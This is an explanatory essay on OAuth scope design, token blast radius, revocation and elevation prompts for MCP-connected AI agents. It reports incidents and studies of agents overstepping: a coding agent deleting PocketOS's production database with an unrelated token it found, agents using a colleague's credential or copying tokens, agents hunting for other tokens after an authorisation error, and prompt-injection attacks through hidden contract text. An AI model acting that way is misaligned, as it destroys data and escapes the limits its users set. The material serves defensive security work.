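If a client has all six of the file server's scopes but used only `files:read` and `calendar:read`, the unused share is 4/6, or 67%. This formula doesn't work for omnibus scopes. A client with only `full-access` uses its one scope, so its unused share is zero. The operator would have to count tools instead. If the client used only the five reading tools, it left 7 of the 12 tools (58%) unused. A high figure doesn't prove over-granting, since an agent may need some tools only once a year, but it would show the operator which clients to check.

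### Cloudflare's optional scopes

Cloudflare's *Improved OAuth experience for consent and management* (2026) announced in April that users could choose which of their accounts an application could access. This narrows access by resource, which a scope such as `files:read` doesn't do.

The August change lets developers mark some of an application's scopes as optional, which users can then deselect on the consent page. In an example from Vargas and colleagues, an application requests four scopes and marks two as optional. The user has to accept the other two or refuse the whole request. The access token contains only the scopes the user approved, so the application has to check which ones it received. Vargas and colleagues say this is useful for MCP servers, for example, because a server might request every permission an agent could conceivably use.

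In the running example, the agent's developer could make `files:read` required and the other five scopes optional. A user who kept only `files:read` and `calendar:read` would give the agent five tools instead of 12.

Optional scopes are only a partial remedy. Developers have to opt in, and one who wants broad access can leave every scope required. The optional scopes are selected by default, so a user who clicks through grants everything. The feature also can't divide an omnibus scope such as `full-access`, which the user can only accept or decline as a whole. Other services already allow partial consent. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Optional OAuth Scopes, Letting Developers Mark What Users May Decline* (2026) identifies the new element as the developer's control over which scopes users can decline.

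### What narrow scopes can't express

Even the narrowest scope at the file server leaves out much of what a user means. Someone who asks an agent to email a contract summary to the legal department has to grant `mail:send`. Because this scope doesn't record the purpose, the recipient or the number of uses, it also lets the agent send any other message to anyone, any number of times, until the token expires.

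These details affect whether people want to give permission. *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (2021) found that context influenced how users saw an app's permissions, in line with earlier work on the purpose of a permission. Applications' needs also differ in these details. Li and colleagues analysed 218 OAuth apps and found that 155 needed to perform only actions that met specific conditions, such as saving to a particular folder. Nine needed access only once, during installation.

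An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) can express such limits. The client sends a structured description of the access it wants in a parameter called `authorization_details`. For the contract summary, it might look like this:

```json
[{
  "type": "https://mcp.example.com/send-mail",
  "locations": ["https://mcp.example.com"],
  "actions": ["send"],
  "recipients": ["legal@example.com"],
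  "max_messages": 1,
  "purpose": "Send the summary of the supplier contract"
}]
```

The `type` field identifies the rules for the rest of the object. The standard defines common fields, including `locations` and `actions`, while the company would define `recipients`, `max_messages` and `purpose` itself. The authorisation server can show these details to the user and include the approved version in the token.

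The MCP server still has to enforce these restrictions. It can easily compare the recipient with the approved address. To enforce the limit of one message, it has to keep a count that survives restarts and covers every copy of the server. It can display and log the purpose, but it can't reliably determine whether a message serves that purpose.

Adoption is also difficult. Li and colleagues point out that service providers would have to change their APIs without breaking existing applications. The MCP specification doesn't include Rich Authorization Requests among the standards it builds on. Servers can advertise the types they support in an RFC 9728 field, `authorization_details_types_supported`, but a general-purpose client that can't choose between six scope names is unlikely to be able to fill in a company's custom fields. The approach is more practical for a company that controls both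 the agent and the server.

*OAuthHub* takes another approach that doesn't require the provider's cooperation. A program on the user's own device fetches the data with a broad permission, filters it, and gives the application only what the user approved. Users have to install the program, which added an average of 195 milliseconds per request on a computer and 849 on a phone.

### The case for broad scopes

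A client can request several narrow scopes on one consent page, so it doesn't need an omnibus scope to avoid repeated prompts. An agent that needs to read files, read the calendar and create events can request `files:read`, `calendar:read` and `calendar:write` together. The user sees one prompt, as with `full-access`, but the agent gets six tools instead of 12. The usual argument for broad scopes is that they reduce prompts, which interrupt work when they are frequent and may teach people to click without reading. That is a good reason to request related permissions together, but not to combine them all in an omnibus scope. An omnibus scope avoids a further prompt only if the agent later needs something that the developer didn't foresee.

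Simpler integration is a better argument for omnibus scopes. GitLab's `mcp` scope replaced a confusing request for 25 scopes with one, and clients don't have to understand GitLab's permissions to use it. It is still an omnibus scope, because GitLab's *Add new "mcp" access token scopes* defines it as complete read and write access to the MCP endpoint, so an agent that only has to read issues can also make changes. But the token works only with the MCP tools, and the user's own permissions still apply, so it is much safer than a token with `api` and `sudo`. GitLab could keep most of the simplicity by splitting `mcp` into separate read and write scopes.

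Detailed scopes also have drawbacks. Li and colleagues found that apps' needs varied so much that providers would struggle to offer a permission for each, and developers would struggle to learn them all. A server with 12 tools doesn't need 12 scopes. The file server's six scopes already separate reading from writing and account management from everything else, which probably provides most of the benefit.

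Broad scopes would also matter less if something else checked each action. *Options, Not Clicks* notes that the MCP specification requires agent applications to get the user's consent before any tool call, but the protocol can't enforce this. Someone who steals the token can call the server without using the agent application. A policy check on the server would still apply to the thief. Surapani and colleagues recommend deciding whether to allow each action when the agent calls the tool, but they also list this kind of runtime enforcement among the main unsolved problems, so for now it is a weak reason to issue a token that covers everything.

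## Blast radius: how much a stolen or misused token can do

A token's blast radius is everything its holder can do with it before it expires or someone revokes it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in AI agents, describes one common measure, the set of resources a subject can reach in a graph of permissions. For tokens, counting pairs of an operation and a resource is better, because reading a contract and deleting it have very different consequences.

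Let (o, r) again be an operation o on a resource r, and Priv(U) the set of operations that the user may perform. A pair is in the blast radius if all of these are true:

- A service that holds r accepts the token (audience).
- The token's scopes allow o at that service (scope).
- (o, r) ∈ Priv(U) (the user's own rights).

The holder can use these pairs only until the token expires or someone revokes it. The user's own rights limit the token only if the server checks them. Suppose an ordinary employee's agent has a token with all six of the file server's scopes. The server will run all 12 tools if it checks only the scopes, but if it also looks up the employee's permissions, it will refuse the three `admin:users` tools and run the other nine.

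### How scope and audience failures multiply

A stolen token with the scope `files:read` gives access to three tools on the file server. If the user is an administrator, a token with all six scopes gives access to 12. Suppose two other company servers skip the audience check. Each has 10 tools behind the same six scope names, including three behind `files:read`.

| Token's scopes | Tools if only the file server accepts it | Tools if all three servers accept it |
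|---|---|---|
| `files:read` | 3 | 9 |
| All six | 12 | 32 |

The missing audience checks add six tools to the narrow token's reach and 20 to the broad token's. If the servers were all the same size, a token's reach would be the number of servers that accept it times the number of tools it allows at each, so the effects of the two failures multiply. Either remedy alone therefore helps a lot. Narrower scopes reduce the reach from 32 tools to nine, and audience checks reduce it to 12.

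The blast radius also grows with how long access lasts, which can be measured in tool-hours, the number of tools multiplied by the hours of access. A token that reaches 32 tools for one hour gives its holder 32 tool-hours. A thief who also has the refresh token and renews access for 30 days gets 32 × 720 = 23,040 tool-hours. By comparison, a `files:read` token that reaches three tools at one server for one hour gives 3 tool-hours.

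### Why a count misleads

These figures are useful for comparing two tokens at the same servers, but they measure harm poorly. Three tools that only read data might reach ten documents or every contract the company has signed. Surapani and colleagues recommend limiting an agent's privileges at several levels, including the arguments it can give a tool and the data the tool returns, neither of which is reflected in a count of tools. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) notes that scopes usually don't specify arguments either.

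Tool-hours can also overstate the damage a stolen token can do. A thief may need only a few minutes to copy a folder, so another 700 hours of access add little harm unless new files keep arriving.

The biggest omission is whether anyone can repair the damage. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agent actions into five classes. The examples here apply the classes to the file server:

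| Class | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing changes outside the agent | Opening a file |
| R1, restorable | The agent or its user can restore the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Overwriting a private file that has a saved earlier version |
| R2, compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Creating a meeting that the user can cancel |
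| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person or has no clear limit on effort; changes to access also belong here | Removing a colleague's account |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or make up for the result | Emailing a contract to a stranger |

An operator can then weight each pair in the blast radius B by h(o, r), the loss that would remain after any recovery:

weighted reach = Σ h(o, r), summed over all pairs in B

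Suppose the operator measures loss in hours of repair work. Thirty read-only tools at one hour each add up to 30 hours. Damage from one tool that deletes the customer database might take 200 hours to repair without a backup, more than all thirty combined, or one hour with a working undo button. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be rough estimates. Waghmare and Sufi also caution against using reversibility in place of severity, since an action can do serious harm before anyone reverses it.

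A two-author paper rated 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. Its draft ratings put 333 tools in R0, for tools that change nothing, and 115 in R4, for tools whose changes are irreversible. More than half of the 203 tools that change anything were therefore rated irreversible. The ratings are uncertain. When one author reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, only 75 matched the draft, and 67 of the 73 disagreements moved the tool to a higher class.

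The classes also assume that the agent works for its user. Reading a contract is R0 when the user's agent does it, but if a thief reads it with a stolen token, the contract has reached an outsider, which Waghmare and Sufi class as R4. Tools that read data should therefore get a low weight when assessing the risk of agent mistakes and a much higher one when assessing the risk of theft.

### The PocketOS deletion

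PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one that its customers depended on. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence of events:

1. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing.
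2. The agent ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host.
3. It looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent a single `volumeDelete` request to Railway's API, which asked for no confirmation. The volume held production data, and the deletion took nine seconds.
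5. The volume's backups disappeared with it. The newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old.

On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

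When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Futurism points out that Crane's account relies heavily on this reply, and a language model's explanation of its own action may be wrong. The request is not in doubt, because Railway published the same command.

Railway recovered the database. Crane posted on 27 April that the company's chief executive had confirmed this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane's that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and that the API carried out the agent's request immediately. The two accounts differ on three points.

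Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane wrote that Railway didn't limit tokens by operation, environment or resource, and that every token was "effectively root". Abdelwahab replied that Railway had tokens for a whole account, for one workspace and for one project or environment, plus OAuth for third-party applications. PocketOS's token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab conceded that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. Crane was wrong about environments and resources but seems to have been right about operations, because the three kinds of token differ only in where they work. If the domains belonged to the production project, a token for that project could probably still have deleted the volume.

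The accounts also disagree about the backups. Crane said they were gone, and quoted Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made them look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. The data survived, but PocketOS depended on Railway's staff to restore it, so for PocketOS the deletion was R3 in Waghmare and Sufi's terms.

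The third disagreement concerns Railway's MCP server, which played no part in the deletion. Crane warned that it used the same authorisation model as the token in the incident. Abdelwahab says that users sign in through a browser and choose which projects to share, and that the server issues short-lived tokens and offers a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab concludes that an agent can't "go rogue" through it, but this goes too far, because an agent can also misuse the tools it has.

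Railway already waited 48 hours before permanently removing volumes deleted through its dashboard. After the incident, it extended this delay to deletions through the API so that an overeager agent can't wipe out data "in a single round-trip" (Railway, *Changelog #0288*).

### Misuse without theft

An agent that PocketOS had chosen to run found a token on the company's own machine and sent it to the service that had issued it. Nobody stole the token, and an audience check would have passed. Binding the token to a key wouldn't have helped either if the agent could also use the key.

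The agent also had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. Crane concludes that such instructions are only advice, and that the API and the token system have to enforce limits. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an analysis of security in multi-agent systems, also argues that infrastructure should make every authorisation decision, because a hijacked model that controls access can grant it to an attacker.

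Some agents have used credentials that nobody gave them. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested three coding models by continuing 100 real coding sessions with each. The agent had to upload some code, but the service rejected its credential, and a colleague's valid one was in a nearby file. Depending on the model, the agent used the colleague's credential in one to six of the 100 sessions. At the lowest rate, 1%, an agent that met this situation 100 times would have a 63% chance of using the credential at least once, if each occasion were independent. Lim and Neo also cite a report by OpenAI that its model GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart a stalled job, although the user had asked only to keep the job alive.

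An attacker can also cause misuse by planting instructions in text that the agent reads. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) tested how much a token's scope matters when such an attack succeeds. The experiment ran five small language models through 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. It recorded each model's next request after the model had read the planted text, then replayed the same request with different tokens. With a broad token, 8.9% to 37.8% of the decisions led to a harmful action, depending on the model, while none did with a token limited to the task's own actions and resources.

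Any working scope check would have produced that zero, because Hagverdiyev wrote each task's permissions by hand and counted a request as harmful if it fell outside them. The more informative result is that the scoped tokens never blocked a permitted request. In a smaller test on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with its own scoring, attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with broad tokens and in none with scoped ones. The agents completed the user's task about equally often, in five runs with broad tokens and six with scoped ones.

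Binding the scoped tokens to a key made no measurable difference in the main experiment, because the scopes had already stopped every harmful request. Key binding also protects against the use of stolen tokens, and these requests came from the token's rightful holder.

### Static API keys

The PocketOS agent sent its token to Railway's API without using an MCP server, so the Model Context Protocol's rules on audience, scopes and consent didn't apply to that request. Those rules also don't cover the static API keys that local MCP servers use, and many remote servers use such keys too.

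A static key often lacks the limits that an OAuth token can have. For example, anyone with a password for Prisma Postgres, a hosted database, can read and write the whole database, because the service can't restrict a password to certain tables or make it read-only (Datta, 2026, *Railway's security incident*). OAuth alone doesn't guarantee that a token expires, though. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) notes that the Agent2Agent protocol uses OAuth but sets no strict expiry for tokens that allow sensitive operations, so an attacker can use a leaked token later.

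*Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate attack on Railway in October 2026. The attacker exploited a flaw in the build system, which turns customers' code into running applications, and stole a credential from it. Railway had intended the credential only for completing builds, but an internal service that schedules build tasks treated its holder as a trusted client and let the attacker read the histories of other builds, including some customers' secrets. This was in effect an audience failure, although the report doesn't describe an OAuth token.

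Over the whole attack, the intruder obtained secrets from at most 1.85% of customer workspaces, or about 100,000. Railway believes the intruder was after keys for AI services. Theft of such a key can cost its owner money. According to TechRadar (2026), stolen keys led to about $740,000 of unauthorised use.

One defence is to keep keys where the agent can't read them. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tests a design in which the agent names the service to call, and a trusted component adds the key and sends it only to that service's configured address. With this design, PocketOS's agent couldn't have found the domain token by searching files. But if the component had accepted any request to Railway, the agent could still have used it to delete the volume.

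### The cost of revoking a broad token

The Model Context Protocol guidance warns that revoking a token with maximum privileges "disrupts all workflows". Suppose a company uses one `full-access` token to summarise contracts, schedule meetings, send reports and create accounts for new staff. If the token leaks from the contract summariser's log, revoking it to shut out the thief also stops all four jobs. With a separate narrow token for each job, the company could revoke the summariser's `files:read` token and leave the other three jobs running.

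An operator who knows that revoking a token will stop four jobs may wait until the evening, or look for proof of theft first. The thief still has access during that time, so the attack can last longer when revocation is disruptive.

An operator that revokes a token may not know which jobs will stop. In July 2025 the UK's Ministry of Justice (2025) revoked a GitHub token that had leaked to the public. Its follow-up actions included finding out where the token was being used and "what's broken".

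Railway's response to a stolen build credential caused disruption on a larger scale. The attacker stole the credential at 07:28 UTC on 20 October. An alert reached an engineer at 13:58, and Railway replaced the credential at 17:28, ten hours after the theft. The next day, after the attacker had got in again by another route, Railway invalidated every user session and token. Cooper and colleagues report that Railway also halted builds twice, and that the second halt lasted more than 39 hours for some customers. Railway spent part of that time strengthening the build system, so revocation doesn't account for all of it.

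Having many credentials makes it harder to revoke them all. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, believed it had replaced every credential involved in an attack on 11 May, but it had missed one, and an attacker used it. Replacing a credential can also leave the old one working. Datta warns that creating a new connection string for Prisma Postgres doesn't disable the old one.

### What each remedy reduces

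The main remedies act on different parts of the blast radius:

| Remedy | What it reduces | Would it have helped PocketOS? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower scopes | The operations a token allows | Yes, because a token for domains alone couldn't delete a volume |
| Shorter lifetimes | The time a token works | Only if the token had expired before the agent found it |
| Separate tokens per task | What one leak exposes and what one revocation stops | No, because the token for domains had full access anyway |
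| Delayed deletion | The lasting harm from a deletion | Yes, because PocketOS could have undone it |

Narrower scopes help most against an agent's mistakes, and many of the permissions granted are often unnecessary. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which identities used only 1% of their permissions on cloud services, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. It also cites a test of 11 AI agents in 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose a tool with excess privileges in more than 30% of cases, although a less powerful one would have been enough. An agent with broad permissions may use the excess even when nobody attacks it. But a customer can't narrow a token if the service offers nothing narrower, as PocketOS found with domains.

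Short token lifetimes limit the damage from theft more than the damage from mistakes. If a thief copies a one-hour token at a random moment, it will work for another 30 minutes on average, which may be long enough to copy a folder but not to monitor it for a month. A mistaken deletion that takes nine seconds fits within any practical lifetime.

The benefit of a short token lifetime also depends on where the token leaks. If a server's log exposes the access token but not the refresh token, the thief's access ends when the access token expires. A client may store both in the same place, and a thief who reads that storage can keep renewing access until someone revokes it. Similarly, if Railway's build credential had lasted only an hour, it would have expired long before the alert, but the attacker might have been able to read its replacement from the same machine.

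PocketOS had created a token for one task, which shows that separate tokens need separate permissions. Without those, separate tokens only make revocation easier. The tokens also have to be stored in different places, because an agent that can read four narrow tokens in one folder has the combined permissions of all four. Short lifetimes help with the extra record-keeping, because a forgotten token will expire by itself.

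Delayed deletion makes one dangerous operation reversible without changing what the token can do. It works no matter which credential the agent finds, including a static key. The service has to store deleted data for longer, which users may not want when they delete something for privacy. Delayed deletion also gives little protection if the same token can permanently delete the data before the delay ends. Even when the data can be restored, applications stop working until someone notices the deletion and reverses it.

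Undoing a mistake can itself destroy data. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a whole file erased any edits made after the agent's change. Merging the versions preserved later edits to a different paragraph, but a person had to resolve edits to the same line. PocketOS faced a similar risk because its customers were already working from the three-month-old backup when Railway recovered the original database.

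## Privilege chaining past elevation prompts

When an agent needs a scope that its token lacks, its client has to go back to the authorisation server, which normally asks the user for consent again in what is called an elevation prompt. If the token already has the scope, the user doesn't see this prompt. Model Context Protocol's security guidance calls the resulting risk privilege chaining and describes it in one line, saying that an attacker can "immediately invoke high-risk tools without further elevation prompts". The attacker might have stolen a copy of the token or planted instructions in text that the agent reads.

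### How chaining differs from related risks

Privilege chaining concerns whether anyone has to approve the step from a harmless tool to a dangerous one, while blast radius measures how much a token can reach. Suppose one user approves all six of the file server's scopes at sign-in, and another approves them one at a time during the day. By evening both agents can use the same 12 tools, but the second user had five more chances to refuse.

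Privilege chaining also works without a software flaw, because the token allows the dangerous call and every check works as designed. The guidance describes a case of privilege escalation that does need a flaw, in which malicious code in a web-based client steals a local proxy's token and uses it to run commands on the user's machine. In that case, developers can patch the hole that let the code in.

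Sometimes one tool's output contains the credential for another system. If a file in the contract folder contains a database password, an agent with only the `files:read` scope can read the password and sign in to the database. The file server can't show an elevation prompt for the sign-in, because that request goes to the database. PocketOS's agent found its token in a similar way.

An agent can also cause harm by combining ordinary permissions. *Options, Not Clicks* gives the example of an agent with standing permission to search files and to send email with attachments. It searches the user's home directory, compresses a sensitive file and emails it to an outsider, although the user had not allowed the tools for this purpose.

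### One attack against two tokens

Suppose an administrator asks an agent to summarise a contract from a new supplier. The contract contains hidden instructions to create an account for an outsider, make that account an administrator, and email the contract to the outsider. The agent follows them:

| Step | Scope needed | Token with `files:read` | Token with all six scopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the contract | `files:read` | Runs | Runs |
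| Add the account | `admin:users` | The server refuses, and the user gets a prompt | Runs |
| Make it an administrator | `admin:users` | Runs if the user approved the step before | Runs |
| Email the contract | `mail:send` | The server refuses, and the user gets a prompt | Runs |

With the narrow token, the user makes up to three decisions: one at sign-in, one about `admin:users` and one about `mail:send`. The last two come after the agent has read the hidden instructions, when a refusal can still limit the damage. The user makes only one decision with the broad token, before the agent has opened anything.

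The user sees no prompt between adding an account and promoting it, because both tools use the same scope. If the user had approved `admin:users` that morning to add a colleague, and the client still held that token, the client would also add the outsider's account without a prompt. An elevation prompt therefore protects only the first use of a scope.

Even the first use of a scope may not produce a prompt. In the specification, the authorisation server interacts with the user only "if necessary" (Model Context Protocol). A company could configure its authorisation server to grant `admin:users` to approved applications automatically. The client would still have to request the scope, but the user wouldn't be asked to approve it.

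### The Vercel breach

In April 2026 the hosting company Vercel disclosed that an attacker had entered its internal systems. The attack began at Context.ai, a small AI company whose AI Office Suite offered agents that could build documents, presentations and spreadsheets and act in the user's other applications.

Both companies published statements. Vercel (2026) describes the takeover of an employee's account and what followed, while Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) covers the permissions and the stolen tokens:

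| Link in the chain | What the companies state | What they don't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Broad grant | At least one Vercel employee appears to have signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions | Which scopes this included |
| Token theft | An intruder entered Context.ai's cloud systems in March and likely took OAuth tokens belonging to some users | How the intruder got in |
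| Workspace takeover | The attacker used the access gained through Context.ai to take over the employee's Google Workspace account | How a stolen token led to control of the whole account |
| Entry to Vercel | The Workspace account gave the attacker access to the employee's Vercel account, and from there to a Vercel environment | How the attacker made each move |
| Customer secrets | The attacker read environment variables that weren't marked as sensitive | Which systems the attacker went through to reach them |

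Vercel states its links in the chain as fact. Context.ai hedges on the grant and the theft, and says only that the intruder "appears" to have used a stolen token to enter Vercel's Workspace. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October without providing the missing details.

The origin of the theft is also uncertain. It may have started with password-stealing malware that, according to the security company Hudson Rock, had infected a Context.ai employee's computer in February (The Hacker News, 2026). Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) lists the infection as confirmed and cites Context.ai's statement among its sources, but that statement doesn't mention malware.

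Only the early part of this chain resembles privilege chaining as the guidance defines it. The employee had approved all the permissions at the start, so the thief could use them without a new consent request. After the takeover, a prompt would have given little protection, because an attacker who controls an account may be able to approve requests as its owner.

The last step gave the attacker credentials for other systems. Environment variables often hold database passwords and API keys, each of which may give access to another service. Trend Micro cites a Vercel customer whom OpenAI warned on 10 April about a leaked API key. The customer said the key had existed only on Vercel, which disclosed the breach on 19 April. This is one person's account, so it is weak evidence that anyone used or published the stolen keys.

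A narrower grant might have stopped the chain at the Workspace takeover. In its documentation for Workspace add-ons, Google describes a permission that covers only files the application created or opened, and tells developers to replace the broadest Gmail scope with narrower ones. Per-file access might have been enough for the document-building part of Context.ai's product, but not for agents that acted in other applications.

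A grant without email access would have stopped this attacker if they used the employee's email to get into the account, but not if they used some other permission. SlashID, a security vendor, notes that nobody has disclosed the exact scopes, but cites reporting that they included reading Gmail.

Vercel could also have restricted the grant centrally. Averlon, another security vendor, points out that Workspace administrators can block an outside application or limit it to specific Google data, and argues that this would have prevented the initial authorisation. Blocking the application is more reliable because Context.ai would then have had no Vercel token to lose, and because it doesn't depend on employees reading a consent page carefully.

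### How often people approve

The Vercel employee did see a consent page, and apparently allowed everything on it. Elevation prompts provide protection only if users sometimes refuse them. The available measurements are discouraging, but they cover a related kind of prompt, which an agent application shows before it runs a command or tool. Elevation prompts are rarer and open in a browser, so people may treat them differently.

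Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were safe, so these rates don't prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests they pay more attention to some requests than to others.

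In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic used this result to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic reviewer, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where approving a bad command had no consequences for them. People may be more careful with their own files. Still, the decline over a session is what one would expect from fatigue, and the artificial setting alone does not easily explain it.

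People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or deny every action allowed 94% of the required actions but only 40% of the overreaching ones, so they were clearly reading the prompts.

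Approval rates varied widely with the type of action. In that group, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, 35% let it permanently delete an old timesheet, and 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Yan's study used only 18 prompts, which described each action in plain language, and supervising the agent was the participants' only task. The testers in Anthropic's experiment had to judge commands while doing other work. These differences probably explain much of the gap between the two results.

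Fewer prompts don't always lead to better decisions. Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw an average of 11 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them. The comparison is imperfect because these participants saw a prompt only where their own rule was "ask". Still, the result suggests that fatigue isn't the only reason people approve actions they shouldn't.

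Some prompts don't give people enough information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions had gone through automatically, for example because the user had turned prompts off. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the user can't see what the script will do. Because the researchers started with reports of damage, these numbers don't measure how often prompts fail overall.

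For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that people consider, among other things, how risky an action is and whether it fits the task. They also warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so an application shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference.

A malicious request can pass the test of whether it fits the task. If the administrator had asked the agent to "get the new supplier set up", a prompt for `admin:users` would look reasonable. The consent page might show the application and the permission, but it wouldn't mention the hidden text that caused the request. The application's name can also be misleading. Model Context Protocol describes how an attacker's program on the user's machine can start a sign-in while posing as a legitimate agent. The consent page then shows the real agent's name,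 and the attacker receives the authorisation code if the user approves.

### What an elevation prompt still stops

A thief who has only a `files:read` token can't approve an elevation prompt. If the thief calls the tool that adds users, the server returns a 403 error. To get a token with `admin:users`, the thief must get the user to approve a new request or take control of the user's account. A stolen refresh token doesn't help, because under OAuth it can't be used to obtain scopes that the user never granted. The thief could send the user a link and hope for a careless click, but that adds a step that can fail.

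The measured approval rates are weak evidence for this case because they come from people answering prompts from an agent they were already using, while the thief would have to show the user an unexpected prompt.

Even unreliable prompts help somewhat against a misled agent. Suppose an attack needs two new scopes, and the user refuses each request independently with probability p. The chance of at least one refusal is:

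1 − (1 − p)²

If a user has a probability p of catching a malicious request at each prompt, and the prompts are independent, the chance of catching at least one of two requests is 1 − (1 − p)². This is about 25% with the 13.6% from Anthropic's experiment, and about 84% with the roughly 60% from Yan's study. With a broad token the chance is zero, because there are no prompts. The assumption of independence is generous, since a user who has believed a false explanation once will probably believe it again. Adding more prompts may also lower p.

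Prompts also leave a record. The guidance recommends logging which scope a client requested and which the authorisation server granted, with an identifier that links the entries. If a contract summariser requests `admin:users`, the operator can investigate even if the user approved. With a broad token, the same attack produces only successful calls that the client was permitted to make.

A refusal can also lead an agent to look for a way around it. In an example Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, an agent met an authorisation error and, like PocketOS's agent, searched for other tokens instead of asking for permission.

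### Checking each operation on the server

A second barrier doesn't depend on the user's attention. Whenever the server validates a token, it can also decide whether to allow this particular call. It should run an operation o on a resource r for a user U only if all of these are true:

1. The token is valid and names this server as its audience.
2. Its scopes cover o.
3. (o, r) ∈ Priv(U) at the time of the call, meaning that the user may perform the operation.
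4. The company's rules allow this call with these arguments.

A server that treats scopes as sufficient stops after the second condition. Suppose each user below has a token with all six scopes:

| User and call | Server that checks only the token | Server that checks all four conditions |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary employee's agent changes a colleague's role | Runs | Refuses, because the employee can't manage accounts |
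| An administrator loses that role at 09:15, and the agent removes an account at 09:30 | Runs | Refuses, because it looks up the user's current rights |
| An administrator's agent makes an outsider an administrator | Runs | Refuses if company rules require a second administrator's approval |

A scope can't settle these cases because the authorisation server wrote it into the token before the call. It records what the user let the agent do in general, usually without naming the account or file involved, and it doesn't reflect any role the user has since lost.

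The third condition stops an attacker from exceeding the user's rights, but gives no protection when the user already has broad rights. In the supplier attack, the administrator is allowed to create accounts, so only the fourth condition can stop the call, and that requires someone to write a rule. Rules for a few dangerous operations, such as creating administrators or emailing files outside the company, would cover much of the risk at the file server.

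Servers that act for many users need these checks most. Shen and colleagues describe a shared server that uses its own accumulated permissions to handle a low-privilege client's request.

Since the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions, a server that needs to keep data between calls gives the client a handle, such as a shopping cart or workflow ID, and the client sends it back with later calls. An attacker who guesses or steals another user's handle could use it to read or change that user's data. The protocol forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as proof of identity. It recommends storing the data under both the handle and the user ID from the verified token, and rejecting the handle if anyone else presents it.

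MCP uses status 403 both for missing scopes and for insufficient permissions, so the error message should distinguish them. If the ordinary employee's call fails because the employee can't manage accounts, the server shouldn't report a missing scope. If it did, the client might ask the user to approve wider access, which would give the agent a more powerful token without making the call work.

The server can't check whether the user wanted the operation, because it receives a tool name and some arguments without the conversation that led to them. The agent application has more of that context. ConLeash, the system presented in *Options, Not Clicks*, uses it to ask for narrower consent, such as permission to search one project folder instead of permission to use the search tool anywhere. In 50 real agent sessions, it detected 278 of the 291 calls (95.5%) that went beyond what the user had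 allowed.

Anthropic's automatic reviewer, which compares each action with the user's requests, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of agents overstepping, it missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misclassified the action as approved by the user. Both systems run on the agent's side, so neither would stop a thief who calls the MCP server directly.

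## Step-up authorisation: asking for scopes when they are needed

In step-up authorisation, the client starts with a few low-risk scopes and requests another only when a call needs it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) security guidance recommends this approach over large initial grants, and recommends that the starting scopes cover only discovery and reading.

### From refusal to retry

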